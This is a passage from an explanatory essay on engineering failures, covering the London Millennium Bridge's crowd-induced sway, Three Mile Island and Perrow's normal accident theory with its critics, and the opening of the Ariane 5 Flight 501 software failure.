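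Tacoma Narrows is the best example of the five bridges, because investigators can explain how a change in proportions made a known force act in a way that designers had not accounted for. The Dee bridge is nearly as good an example. The untested columns at Quebec fit the pattern, but poor supervision alone might have caused a disaster. The box girders behaved in a new way, but designers had not forgotten much.

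Sibly and Walker also found warnings before each collapse. These suggest that engineers could have discovered the danger in time, but that is harder to judge. The Golden Gate, Deer Isle and Bronx-Whitestone bridges all moved in the wind and are still standing, so in 1940 a moving deck was a reason to investigate but did not by itself show that a bridge would fall. Griggs says that the Quebec Bridge seemed safe almost until it failed.

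When engineers did investigate, their findings helped later designs. The replacement Tacoma Narrows Bridge, opened in 1950, has open trusses 33 feet deep and roadway gratings that let the wind through. The United States now requires wind-tunnel tests for the preliminary design of any bridge built with federal money. In 2002, Scanlan wrote that he knew of no wind disaster comparable to Tacoma Narrows since 1940, although many bridges had continued to move.

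Engineers also responded to the vibrating cables that had worried Petroski. At China's Dongting Lake Bridge, cables 10 inches thick swung as much as 4 feet until engineers fitted dampers, which absorb the motion. Such repairs may be one reason his forecast failed. They still made Petroski uneasy, because he thought each success made engineers more confident that they could fix the next bridge after it was built, even though they did not fully understand why the cables moved.

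## The London Millennium Bridge and the feedback between walkers and deck

London's Millennium Bridge carries pedestrians across the Thames between St Paul's Cathedral and Tate Modern. The engineering firm Arup designed it with the architects Foster and Partners and the sculptor Anthony Caro. It is a very flat suspension bridge whose cables rise only 2.3 metres over the 144-metre centre span. Up to 100,000 people crossed it on its opening day, 10 June 2000, and the deck swayed from side to side whenever it was crowded. Two Arup engineers recall in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* that people had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades. The sway died down when the crowd thinned or stood still.

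Smaller crowds the next day still made the bridge sway at times, and it closed on 12 June. Taylor, whose company made the main dampers, gives the reopening date as 22 February 2002 in *Damper Retrofit of the London Millennium Footbridge*. Petroski's column in American Scientist gives the same month. Two years later he wrote for AISC that the bridge had stayed closed for about three years, but the closure lasted a little over 20 months.

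The sway was an interaction failure between the deck and the pedestrians. Nothing had broken, the deck moved up and down only as much as Arup had calculated, and the pedestrians were walking normally.

### How walkers push a bridge sideways

People walking at a normal pace take about two steps a second, pushing down on the deck with each one. They also push slightly outwards, to the left with the left foot and to the right with the right. This sideways push repeats every two steps, so its frequency is about one cycle per second (1 hertz, or Hz), half that of the downward push. It is about a tenth as strong.

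Designers had long checked footbridges for the downward force of footsteps, because marching soldiers had caused bridges to collapse, but they neglected the sideways force. When a crowd walks out of step, some people push left while others push right, and engineers assumed that the net sideways force was too small to matter.

That holds while the deck is still. When it moves, people adjust their steps to keep their balance, and this changes how they push. Arup's tests showed that the average sideways force per walker was proportional to the deck's sideways velocity and acted in the same direction. Engineers call this negative damping, because a damper resists motion in proportion to its speed. As the deck sways more, the walkers push harder and increase the sway, much as the wind added energy to the twisting at Tacoma Narrows.

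### The critical number of walkers

Every bridge has some damping of its own, and each walker cancels a little of it. The sway can grow once there are enough walkers to cancel it all. Arup's team published the condition in 2001, in a paper by Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*. One of that team later restated it for designers, with an extra term for where people are on the deck (Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*):

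*N* = 4π*cfM* ÷ (*µk*)

- *N* is the critical number of people walking on the span.
- *c* is the damping ratio, the bridge's own damping as a fraction of the amount that would just stop it swinging back and forth at all.
- *f* is the natural frequency of the sideways sway, in hertz.
- *M* is the modal mass in kilograms, meaning the mass that effectively takes part in the sway.
- *µ* allows for people near the ends of a span, where the deck hardly moves. It is 0.5 for a crowd spread evenly along a span that sways in a smooth arc.
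- *k* is the sideways force per walker for each metre per second of deck velocity. Low and Burnton suggest 300 newton-seconds per metre.

The formula comes from balancing two forces. When the middle of the span moves at velocity *V*, the bridge's damping resists with a force of 4π*cfMV*, while the walkers push with *µkNV*. The velocity cancels out, so no particular size of sway makes a bridge unstable, and even a slight sway can grow when too many people are on it.

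In *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (2005), Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues use a modal mass of 113,000 kilograms, a frequency of 1.03 Hz and a damping ratio of 0.0075 for the north span. The numerator of the formula is then 4π × 0.0075 × 1.03 × 113,000, or about 10,970, and the denominator is 0.5 × 300, or 150. Dividing gives a critical number of about 73 people, on a span that can hold perhaps 700.

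### The crowd tests

Arup measured people walking on moving platforms in two university laboratories, but its engineers thought that only the bridge could reproduce the conditions properly. They began crowd tests there in July 2000 with 100 people. In *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*, Newland, an independent adviser to the bridge's main funder, describes a later test on the north span, before the repair. People walked back and forth across the span at a pace chosen to match its sway, and the organisers added more walkers in stages. The sway increased only slightly until 166 people were walking. Then it grew so suddenly and violently that the test had to stop, with the deck moving about 20 millimetres to each side. The centre span had moved about 70 millimetres to each side on opening day.

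The test gave a threshold more than twice as high as the 73 in the worked example. Strogatz and colleagues point out that adding people in stages makes the threshold look too high, because sway grows very slowly near the critical number and more people arrive before anyone notices it. This can explain only part of the gap, since if *k* were 300, the sway would already double about every 40 seconds with 100 people on the span.

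Low and Burnton report that the sway did not always start as soon as the crowd passed the critical number. People seemed to ignore very small movements until something else, possibly wind, started the deck moving. They advise designers to assume that such a trigger will always occur. The value of 300 is also a provisional figure for all frequencies, and about 130 would fit the north-span test. The formula is therefore better as a cautious design rule than as a prediction of when a particular crowd will make a bridge sway.

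A test that stopped at 150 people would have found the bridge steady. Ingenia concludes that, in general, good performance under smaller crowds does not show what will happen at the critical number. Engineers can learn even less from success here than they could with the hoist beams, because a modest increase in load turns almost no movement into a great deal.

Engineers might still, in principle, be able to estimate the threshold from tests with smaller crowds. In Newland's analysis, each added walker reduces the bridge's remaining damping by the same amount, so with half the critical number on the deck, the motion from a small push should take twice as long to die away as on an empty bridge. They could measure that time and extrapolate to the number of walkers at which the damping runs out. But this would work only if people respond to tiny movements as they do to larger ones, which Low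 and Burnton's observation puts in doubt.

### Choosing dampers

Arup considered making the bridge stiffer, so that it would sway too fast for walkers to drive it. The slowest sideways sway, on the centre span, had a frequency of 0.49 Hz, and Arup wanted to raise it above 1.3 Hz. Roughly tripling a frequency takes nine times the stiffness, and in practice more than ten times, because the extra steel adds weight. The added structure would also have spoiled the bridge's thin profile.

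Arup added damping instead. The critical number of walkers is proportional to the damping ratio, so raising the north span's ratio from 0.0075 to 0.2 would lift its critical number from 73 to about 1,950, far more people than would fit. The centre span needed the most damping because it swayed most slowly. Arup planned for two people per square metre, while the peak on opening day was about 1.5.

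The repair used 37 viscous dampers, which force fluid through small openings, and more than 50 tuned mass dampers, which are weights on springs that absorb motion. Most of the weights guard against vertical movement. Arup had no evidence that crowds could set off the same feedback vertically, but other researchers believed they had seen it, so the firm guarded against that too.

About 2,000 people crossed the bridge three times at set speeds on the evening of 30 January 2002. They then crossed a fourth time, walking as they liked, after the organisers announced that there was food off the bridge for whoever got there first. Taylor gives the peak sideways acceleration as 0.006 *g*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, compared with up to 0.25 *g* on opening day.

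### Whether the walkers fell into step

Within three weeks of the opening, *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (Bridge Design & Engineering, 2000) reported Arup's first explanation, that people had walked in time with one another. In this account, enough people stepped together by chance to move the deck slightly. Others then found it more comfortable to walk in time with the movement, which made it larger.

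Strogatz and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model, using methods from the study of fireflies that flash in unison. Each walker has a phase Θ, which is the point reached in the left-right cycle, and a natural pace Ω. The phase advances at the rate

dΘ/d*t* = Ω + *CA* sin(Ψ − Θ + α),

where *A* is the size of the sway, Ψ is the bridge's own phase, α is a fixed lag and *C* is how strongly people respond to movement. On a still deck *A* is zero and everyone keeps their own pace. As *A* grows, the people whose natural pace is closest to the bridge's frequency lock on to it. In simulations of the north-span test, the sway and the synchrony appeared together at a critical crowd size.

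Strogatz and colleagues chose *C* to match the observed threshold, so the match is not evidence for the model. With the same *C*, the model also gave roughly the right amount of sway and a force proportional to the deck's velocity. They called the equation for the walkers tentative and proposed testing it on people one at a time on a moving platform.

Brian Josephson, a Nobel laureate in physics, had rejected the synchrony explanation in a letter four days after the bridge opened. He compared the crowd to people who all stand up in a small boat and make it rock more as they try to keep their balance. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues develop a similar argument in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (2021). Their co-author Allan McRobie had also worked on the 2005 model.

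Their basic mechanism needs only two people, the first with the left foot down and the second with the right. The first person's foot is out to the left of the body and pushes the deck left, while the second person's foot pushes it equally hard to the right. If the deck moves left, it carries the first person's foot further out, so that leg slants more and pushes harder to the left. It also carries the second person's foot in under the body, so that leg pushes less to the right. The two forces no longer cancel, and the difference pushes the deck the way it is already going, even though neither person has changed the timing of their steps.

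Belykh and colleagues then simulated up to 275 people walking on to a bridge one at a time. In one version, the timing of every walker's steps was fixed, so they could not synchronise, yet the sway still grew rapidly. In another, walkers could synchronise very easily, but did so only after they had cancelled the bridge's damping.

The field evidence also favours this order of events. On opening day, swaying occurred more often on the south span, at 0.77 Hz, and the centre span, at 0.49 Hz, than on the north span, whose frequency of about 1 Hz was closest to a normal walking rhythm. To keep time with the centre span, people would have had to walk at half their usual pace. When crowds crossed the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol after a balloon festival, instruments recorded two sideways motions at once, neither matching the average walking rate. The well-known video of the Millennium Bridge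 shows heads and shoulders moving in time with the deck, but Belykh and colleagues know of no footage that shows the feet doing so.

The weak point in their explanation is its assumption about how people keep their balance. In the simulations, walkers who placed their feet according to their speed relative to the fixed surroundings increased the sway, but those who judged it relative to the deck damped it. The few experiments on this give some support to the first kind of walking. People may also have fallen into step once the deck was moving strongly. *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations*, published in 2025, still gives synchronisation as the cause, while Arup's *The Millennium Bridge* now describes people trying to steady themselves.

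The dampers worked despite this disagreement because Arup had measured the force that walkers exert and did not need to know why they exert it. On either theory, the critical number of walkers is proportional to the bridge's damping. The cause matters more to a designer who hopes to do without dampers. Belykh and colleagues warn that it is dangerous to assume that people have to fall into step, and therefore that a bridge swaying at 0.4 Hz is safe because hardly anyone walks that slowly. Arup's measurements were already evidence against this reasoning, since the engineers had found no lower limit to the frequencies at which walkers could make a bridge sway.

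### What engineers knew before 2000

Arup concluded that the bridge's novel design did not cause the swaying, and that any bridge with a sideways frequency below about 1.3 Hz could sway in the same way under a large enough crowd. The firm had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges* (2005) also reports that the bridge's dynamic characteristics did not differ significantly from those of other footbridges of similar span. Belykh and colleagues qualify this slightly, noting that the bridge was lighter and more flexible sideways than most.

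Crowds had already made very different bridges sway. A 1975 film shows the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large road bridge, swaying under a crowd of demonstrators. The Golden Gate Bridge swung sideways in 1987 under the crowd at its fiftieth anniversary. Petroski wrote in American Scientist that footbridge engineers generally regarded such events on road bridges as anomalies. In 1999 the Passerelle Solferino, a new arch footbridge in Paris, swayed on its opening day and closed at once. Its builders had tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat, but that may have been too few people, and dancers load a deck differently from walkers.

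Researchers had also studied the effect. A 1993 paper in an earthquake engineering journal described a crowded footbridge in Japan that moved more than a centimetre, with at most a fifth of the walkers in step. According to Ingenia, none of the existing descriptions quantified the force, so designers could not calculate the effect. Many of the other cases became widely known only after the London bridge closed and the publicity "jogged memories", as Low and Burnton put it.

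Arup's designers did not foresee the sway, but they could have. Anyone who had collected cases of swaying bridges, as Roebling collected cases of collapsed ones, would have had reason to put a few hundred people on the deck before opening day. The Paris closure probably came too late to change the London design, but it left time for such a test. Nobody had a formula for the sway until Arup ran its tests, so lacking one was more excusable than overlooking the known cases.

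## Three Mile Island and the theory of normal accidents

The Millennium Bridge swayed because of a single feedback between walkers and the deck, which Arup could measure once it knew to look for it. A nuclear power plant has thousands of parts that can affect one another. On 28 March 1979, a few minor faults at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania combined to melt more than half of a reactor's core. Perrow concluded that some systems will have such accidents sooner or later, however carefully people run them.

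### The accident

The reactor was a pressurized water reactor from Babcock & Wilcox. Water in a closed loop, called the coolant, carried heat from the core to the steam generators. There the heat boiled a separate supply of water, called the feedwater, and the steam drove a turbine. High pressure kept the coolant liquid. A tank called the pressurizer held a cushion of steam above its water, and a relief valve at the top let steam out if the pressure rose too high. No instrument measured directly how much water covered the core, so the operators judged it from the water level in the pressurizer.

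Just after four in the morning, the feedwater pumps stopped, probably because water had leaked into the compressed-air system that operated the valves of a purifying unit. The times below come from the President's Commission that investigated the accident.

| Time after the pumps stopped | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The turbine shuts down. The coolant heats up, and the relief valve opens. | Alarms begin, and about 100 sound within minutes. |
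| 8 seconds | Control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction, but the core still gives off some heat. | |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close, but sticks open. | A light suggests that the valve has closed. |
| 14 seconds | Emergency feedwater pumps are running, but closed valves block both pipes. | An operator sees that the pumps are running and misses the lights for the valves. |
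| 1¾ minutes | The steam generators boil dry. | |
| 2 minutes | Two high-pressure injection pumps start adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. | The pressurizer level keeps rising. |
| About 4½ minutes | Injection drops below 100 gallons a minute. | An operator has stopped one pump and cut back the other. |
| 5½ minutes | The coolant starts to boil in the reactor. | The level rises further, and operators drain water out. |
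| 8 minutes | Feedwater reaches the steam generators. | An operator finds the closed valves and opens them. |
| 1¼ to 1¾ hours | The main coolant pumps shake because they are pumping steam as well as water. | Operators switch them off. |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak stops. | Operators close a second valve on the relief pipe. |
| About 3 hours 20 minutes | Full injection resumes, for 18 minutes. | |

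By then as much as two-thirds of the core had stood above the water. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the total, had escaped through the relief valve and the piping the operators were using to drain water.

The operators could have stopped the leak at any time by closing the second valve if they had known that the first was open. The first valve had stuck open once before, a year earlier, and the plant's owner had then added the indicator light. But the light showed only that the controls had signaled the valve to close, not whether it had closed. The very hot pipe below the valve should have been another clue, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the operators were used to the pipe being hot. A maintenance tag also hid one of the two lights showing that the feedwater valves were closed.

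### Why the operators cut off the water

The commission thought that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, above all by cutting back the injection pumps. It also found their training deficient. They had learned never to let the system "go solid", which happens when water fills the pressurizer and leaves no steam cushion. The pressure then becomes hard to control and may damage the plant. When the operators saw that the water level in the pressurizer was high and rising, they concluded that the system had too much water.

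When coolant leaks from most parts of the loop, the pressurizer level falls along with the pressure. This leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so the level rose while the core was losing water. As steam escaped through the leak, water moved up into the pressurizer, and once the coolant boiled, steam in the reactor pushed in more.

Mike Derivan had seen this happen as shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same make of reactor, when its relief valve stuck open on 24 September 1977. His crew cut back the injection pumps too, and for about 20 minutes events closely matched the later ones at Three Mile Island, until he realised what was wrong. The reactor was running at only about 9 per cent of full power, and the core was undamaged.

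Derivan (2014) argues in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* that Babcock & Wilcox trained operators correctly for leaks in the water-filled parts of the system but did not understand a leak from the steam space. An operator who let the system go solid (fill completely with water) on the firm's simulator would fail the certification exam. Like the bridge engineers' methods, the rule about the pressurizer level worked only within limits, and the people who taught it did not know where those limits were. Derivan has an interest in clearing the operators, but his evidence is good, since about a dozen operators at two plants made the same choice 18 months apart.

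The stuck valve was a component failure. It became a disaster because the indicator light misled the operators and their training did not fit this kind of leak, even though the light worked as built and the operators followed their training. Most of the damage therefore came from an interaction failure involving the valve, the light and the training.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow first set out his theory in a 1981 magazine article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, and developed it in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He counted four failures in the accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. He thought operators could easily have handled any of them alone.

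A system has **interactive complexity**, in Perrow's sense, when its parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. In what he called a linear system, trouble follows a familiar path. If a machine in the middle of an assembly line breaks, the stations after it run out of work, and everyone can see why. But if a chemical plant uses waste heat from a late stage to warm an earlier one, a fault near the end can upset something near the beginning. Complexity also increases when parts stand close together, share a supply or do several jobs, and when operators must rely on indirect readings such as the pressurizer level.

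**Tight coupling** means that a problem in one part of a system quickly affects others, with little slack or delay and few substitutes. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in some other manufacturers' designs. A university is loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or postpone a course.

Perrow placed different systems on a chart with these two properties as its axes. These are some of his examples:

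| | Linear | Interactively complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly lines, the post office | Universities, research firms |

A **normal accident**, or system accident, requires both complexity and tight coupling. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody expected, and tight coupling lets the trouble spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, although they may be very rare. A dam can also fail disastrously, but usually because one part gives way for a reason engineers can understand.

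Perrow also thought the two properties require opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling favours central control, because the response must be fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. Complexity favours leaving decisions to the operators, who are closest to the small failures and have the best chance of understanding them. He doubted that an organisation could do both at once.

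### Why tests cannot cover every combination

A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 possible triples. With 100 parts, that is 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island, and a system with 100 parts has about 3.9 million possible sets of four.

The order of events may matter as well. Three parts can fail in six different orders, so the triples give 970,200 sequences, and the sets of four give about 94 million. Running one test a minute, day and night, would take about 22 months for the triples and 179 years for the sets of four. These counts leave out timing, such as whether a valve stays closed for eight minutes or eight hours. They also assume only 100 parts, while Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves alone.

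Most of these combinations are harmless, and engineers can rule out many of them by design. If 100 machines stand in a line and each affects only the next, engineers have to check only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Interactive complexity is, in effect, the number of pairs an engineer has to worry about.

Simultaneous faults are also more common than one might expect. If each of 100 parts is faulty 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more will be faulty at once about 26 per cent of the time. Much of the equipment at Three Mile Island was in poor repair, and a shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Yet operators practised responding only to accidents with a single main cause, because nobody could train them for all the combinations.

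Adding ten safety devices to a system of 100 parts increases the number of pairs of parts by 21 per cent and the number of triples by a third. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that safeguards can create new kinds of accident in this way. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. After Three Mile Island, the industry gave operators new instructions about the injection pumps. The instructions proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the industry replaced them with ones closer to the originals.

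Perrow therefore thought that more safeguards and better training would not be enough for systems whose accidents could kill hundreds of people or contaminate large areas. He thought society should abandon some of these systems and shrink others, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

### Whether Three Mile Island was a normal accident

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, rejects Perrow's main example. In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (2001), he argues that bad management, particularly failures to pass on information, explains the accident.

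Babcock & Wilcox had plenty of information to pass on. After the Davis-Besse incident, one of its engineers, Kelly, suggested new guidance for operators. A colleague, Walters, replied that the Davis-Besse crew had acted correctly, given their training. A more senior engineer, Dunn, pressed for the guidance 13 months before Three Mile Island, and the question went to the customer service division. Months later, Walters met a manager from that division at the water cooler and asked about it. The manager said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off, leaving Walters unsure which problem he meant.

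Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, worked out on paper how a rising pressurizer level could mislead operators into cutting back the pumps. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978 and took nine months to answer. The commission found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at the company's plants and that the company had not told its customers.

Perrow had described most of these warnings in 1981, and did not think they made the accident preventable. American nuclear plants sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety problems a year, and he argued that the important ones stand out only after an accident. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox were seriously worried about going solid, so the warning conflicted with another safety concern. Even with better instructions, operators would have needed to recognise which kind of leak they had. He quoted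 "I'll see it when I believe it", the organisational theorist Karl Weick's reversal of a familiar saying.

This explains how a competent company could miss a warning, but it does not show that the company was bound to miss it. Michelson had described the mechanism, and it had already occurred at Davis-Besse, a nearly identical plant. Both warnings were much stronger than a typical report among the 2,000. A short notice telling operators to keep the pumps running while the pressure was low might well have saved the core, so Hopkins has the better case about this accident.

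Perrow's broader claim could still be true of combinations that nobody has described, but it is weaker without its best example because Hopkins finds few other accidents that fit. Hopkins also thinks Perrow wanted to stop people blaming front-line operators, and points out that an explanation based on management does this equally well.

### Which other accidents count

Perrow himself used the label sparingly. In *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia entry, he discussed the chemical leak in Bhopal, India, the Chernobyl reactor explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He judged that none was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in every case.

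Perrow thought that ordinary component failures cause far more accidents than interactions between failures do. Companies could prevent them, but often don't, because they are under pressure to produce and other people suffer much of the harm. Investigators may also blame an operator when they should examine the design. This is a plausible account of many disasters, but it is largely the kind of explanation Hopkins favours.

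The Bhopal disaster, which Perrow says killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, led him to ask why such catastrophes are so rare. The American government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because a catastrophe also requires conditions such as the wrong wind and a crowd nearby that has had no warning. A plant may therefore go decades without a disaster partly through luck.

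Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, applied Perrow's definitions and reached the opposite conclusion, that both Bhopal and Chernobyl meet his criteria. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the concepts are too poorly defined to settle what the theory covers.

It is also hard to say what would prove the theory wrong. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a clean record never rules out a future accident, and that the answer may depend on where an investigator draws the system's boundary. In 1981 Perrow expected about 16 more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. No American power reactor melted down in the next four decades, but "near accident" is too loose a term for that to settle whether he was right.

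In response, Perrow cited a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and, in his view, supported the theory. He also admitted that he and others had overestimated how tightly coupled the world was. Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would set off failures across whole economies. Some computers failed, but the failures stayed isolated. Programmers had repaired many systems in advance, so this was only a partial test of coupling, but it suggests that even experts find coupling hard to judge from the outside.

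### Organisations that seem to avoid accidents

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few disasters, which they called high-reliability organisations. Their main cases were an electricity grid, air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. Weick later joined them. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features that such researchers consider important, including backups, constant training, learning from near misses, and authority for the people closest to the danger.

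On paper, aircraft carriers have a steep military hierarchy, but Rochlin and colleagues found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. The Navy did not punish anyone for being wrong. Almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months, which kept everyone teaching or learning. Carriers are evidence against Perrow's view that an organisation cannot be centralised and decentralised at the same time.

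A cable across the deck catches each aircraft as it lands, and the crew has to adjust four machines to the aircraft's weight beforehand. As a check, up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening in for anything unusual. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the *Enterprise*, which required about a million separate settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years.

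Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. The counts are not adjusted for how much the Navy flew, and part of the drop came from better equipment. In the 1950s, carriers began to replace straight decks with angled ones and gained new landing aids.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that air traffic control and aircraft carriers do not contradict Perrow, because these systems are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart so that they have time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, a carrier can usually delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. The only decision that sailors on deck can make on their own is to stop. Stopping is normally safe on a carrier, but at Three Mile Island the operators did their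 worst damage by switching pumps off.

The researchers also studied only parts of larger organisations, as *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges. The *Enterprise*, whose crew set its landing gear so reliably, ran aground off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues thought an unusually demanding exercise might have been partly to blame.

The carrier research still has practical value. A company that let its engineers stop work as easily as a sailor can stop flight operations might have acted on Dunn's warning. But the research does not show whether those habits would be enough in a system where nobody knows which action is safe.

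### Sagan and the nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory because it was the case where high-reliability theory seemed most likely to hold. The military had strict discipline, plenty of money and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and no accidental nuclear war had happened.

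But Sagan found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. A summary of his research, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons why organisations struggle to keep nuclear weapons safe. Backup devices can share a hidden weakness. Tight coupling spreads failures quickly. The people involved have interests to protect, which limits what they learn from accidents. Perrow accepted this last point as an important addition to his theory, although Hopkins thinks additions of this kind replace the theory instead of extending it.

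Near misses are hard to interpret as evidence because each one includes both a failure and a recovery. Sagan thought that individual common sense had often prevented disaster when the system had not. A high-reliability theorist could reply that good organisations train people to use their common sense, as aircraft carriers do. At the end of his book, in a passage that *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces, Sagan wrote that the military had been less successful than people knew, but more successful than they "should have reasonably expected".

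Sagan's cases show that a long run without a catastrophe can hide many partial failures, but not how likely a catastrophe was. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, describes the dispute's core arguments as remarkably stable.

### When backups help

The two sides disagree most directly about redundancy, which means having a second part or person ready to do a job if the first fails. The case for redundancy is that two safety devices that fail independently will rarely fail together. If each fails once in 100 uses, both should fail together only once in 10,000.

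Suppose, however, that a single cause, such as the loss of a shared power supply or the same maintenance mistake on both, disables the two devices once in 1,000 uses. The pair then fails at least ten times as often as first calculated, and a third device with the same weakness hardly helps. Engineers call the loss of several devices to one cause a common-mode failure, which is one form of correlated failure. A Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same small seals off each of them. At Three Mile Island, three emergency feedwater pumps started, but none could deliver water because the valves in both pipes were closed, possibly since a routine test two days earlier. The commission thought that the eight-minute delay in supplying water did not affect the outcome much, though it distracted the operators.

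Sagan gives two further reasons why backups can do harm. People may take less care because they expect someone else to catch a mistake, or they may take bigger risks because they have extra protection. He applied all three arguments to the number of guards at nuclear sites. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force and found support for two of the three. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replies that such arguments are a reason to plan carefully but don't rule out a substantial benefit from extra guards.

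Bunn's reply also applies to machines. The carrier's landing system is highly redundant, and it works partly because the four machines are in separate compartments with separate crews, so one crew's mistake is unlikely to affect all four. A backup is most useful when it does not share the main system's weaknesses, but engineers may not discover a shared weakness until both systems have failed.

Redundancy also does not prevent accidents in which every part works as specified. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal. The software's engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software switched off the engines. The legs and the software had both behaved as specified, so a second copy of the software would also have switched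 off the engines.

They argue that Perrow is too pessimistic because he treats redundancy as the only engineering answer. Engineers can often make a system safer by making it simpler. They can remove a dangerous material, separate parts that do not need to affect each other, or shape two plugs so that nobody can connect them wrongly. They can also limit the harm without predicting its cause. For example, a ship's designer can provide lifeboats without knowing why the ship might sink.

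Perrow had also recommended simpler and looser designs, so the disagreement is mostly about how far designers can take them and what they must give up. Babcock & Wilcox made one such change after the accident. Its reactors had been able to keep running when the turbine stopped, which avoided expensive downtime but relied on the relief valve to release the extra pressure. The company gave up that advantage and made the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did, so that the plant depended less on the valve.

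## Ariane 5: a proven software component used outside its limits

Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, first flew on 4 June 1996, from Kourou in French Guiana. About 30 seconds after lift-off, both guidance units shut down within a twentieth of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up moments later. The units shut down because their software failed in a calculation that the rocket no longer needed, not because a part had broken. The software had worked well on Ariane 5's predecessor, Ariane 4.

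The debris fell over mangrove swamp and savanna, but searchers recovered both units, and their memories still held a record of the error. The independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, explained the accident in about five weeks. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), attributes the accident to errors in the specification and design of the units' software.

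### A number that did not fit

Each guidance unit had gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that worked out which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. The unit sent this information to the main computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. A backup unit with identical hardware and software ran alongside the active one, and the main computer would switch to it at once if the active unit failed.

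Before launch, a rocket's guidance unit has to work out which way is down and which way is north, a step called alignment. The calculation assumes the rocket is standing still on the pad, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. On flight 501 the alignment software kept running anyway, and one of its results, the horizontal bias, grew with the rocket's horizontal speed.

The software stored the horizontal bias as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits can form 65,536 (2¹⁶) patterns. About half of them represent negative numbers, so the largest value that fits is 32,767.

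The board did not publish the values of the horizontal bias, so the figures below are invented to match the timing of the accident. In them, the bias grows by 220 units a second on Ariane 4 and by 1,100 on Ariane 5, because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast.

| Time after lift-off | Bias on Ariane 4 | Bias on Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2,200 | 11,000 |
| 20 s | 4,400 | 22,000 |
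| 29 s | 6,380 | 31,900 |
| 30 s | 6,600 | 33,000 (too large) |
| 40 s (alignment ends) | 8,800 | – |

With these figures, Ariane 4 never uses much more than a quarter of the available range, while Ariane 5 exceeds the full range with ten seconds still to go.

The oversized number caused an error called an exception. The specification required a unit to report any exception, save a record of it and stop its processor. The backup unit did so first, followed by the active unit. The active unit then sent diagnostic data about its failure to the main computer, which treated it as flight data. The data appeared to show a large deviation from the planned course, so the main computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the direction of the airflow, and the air tore its boosters loose. The self-destruct system then destroyed the rocket,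 as designed.

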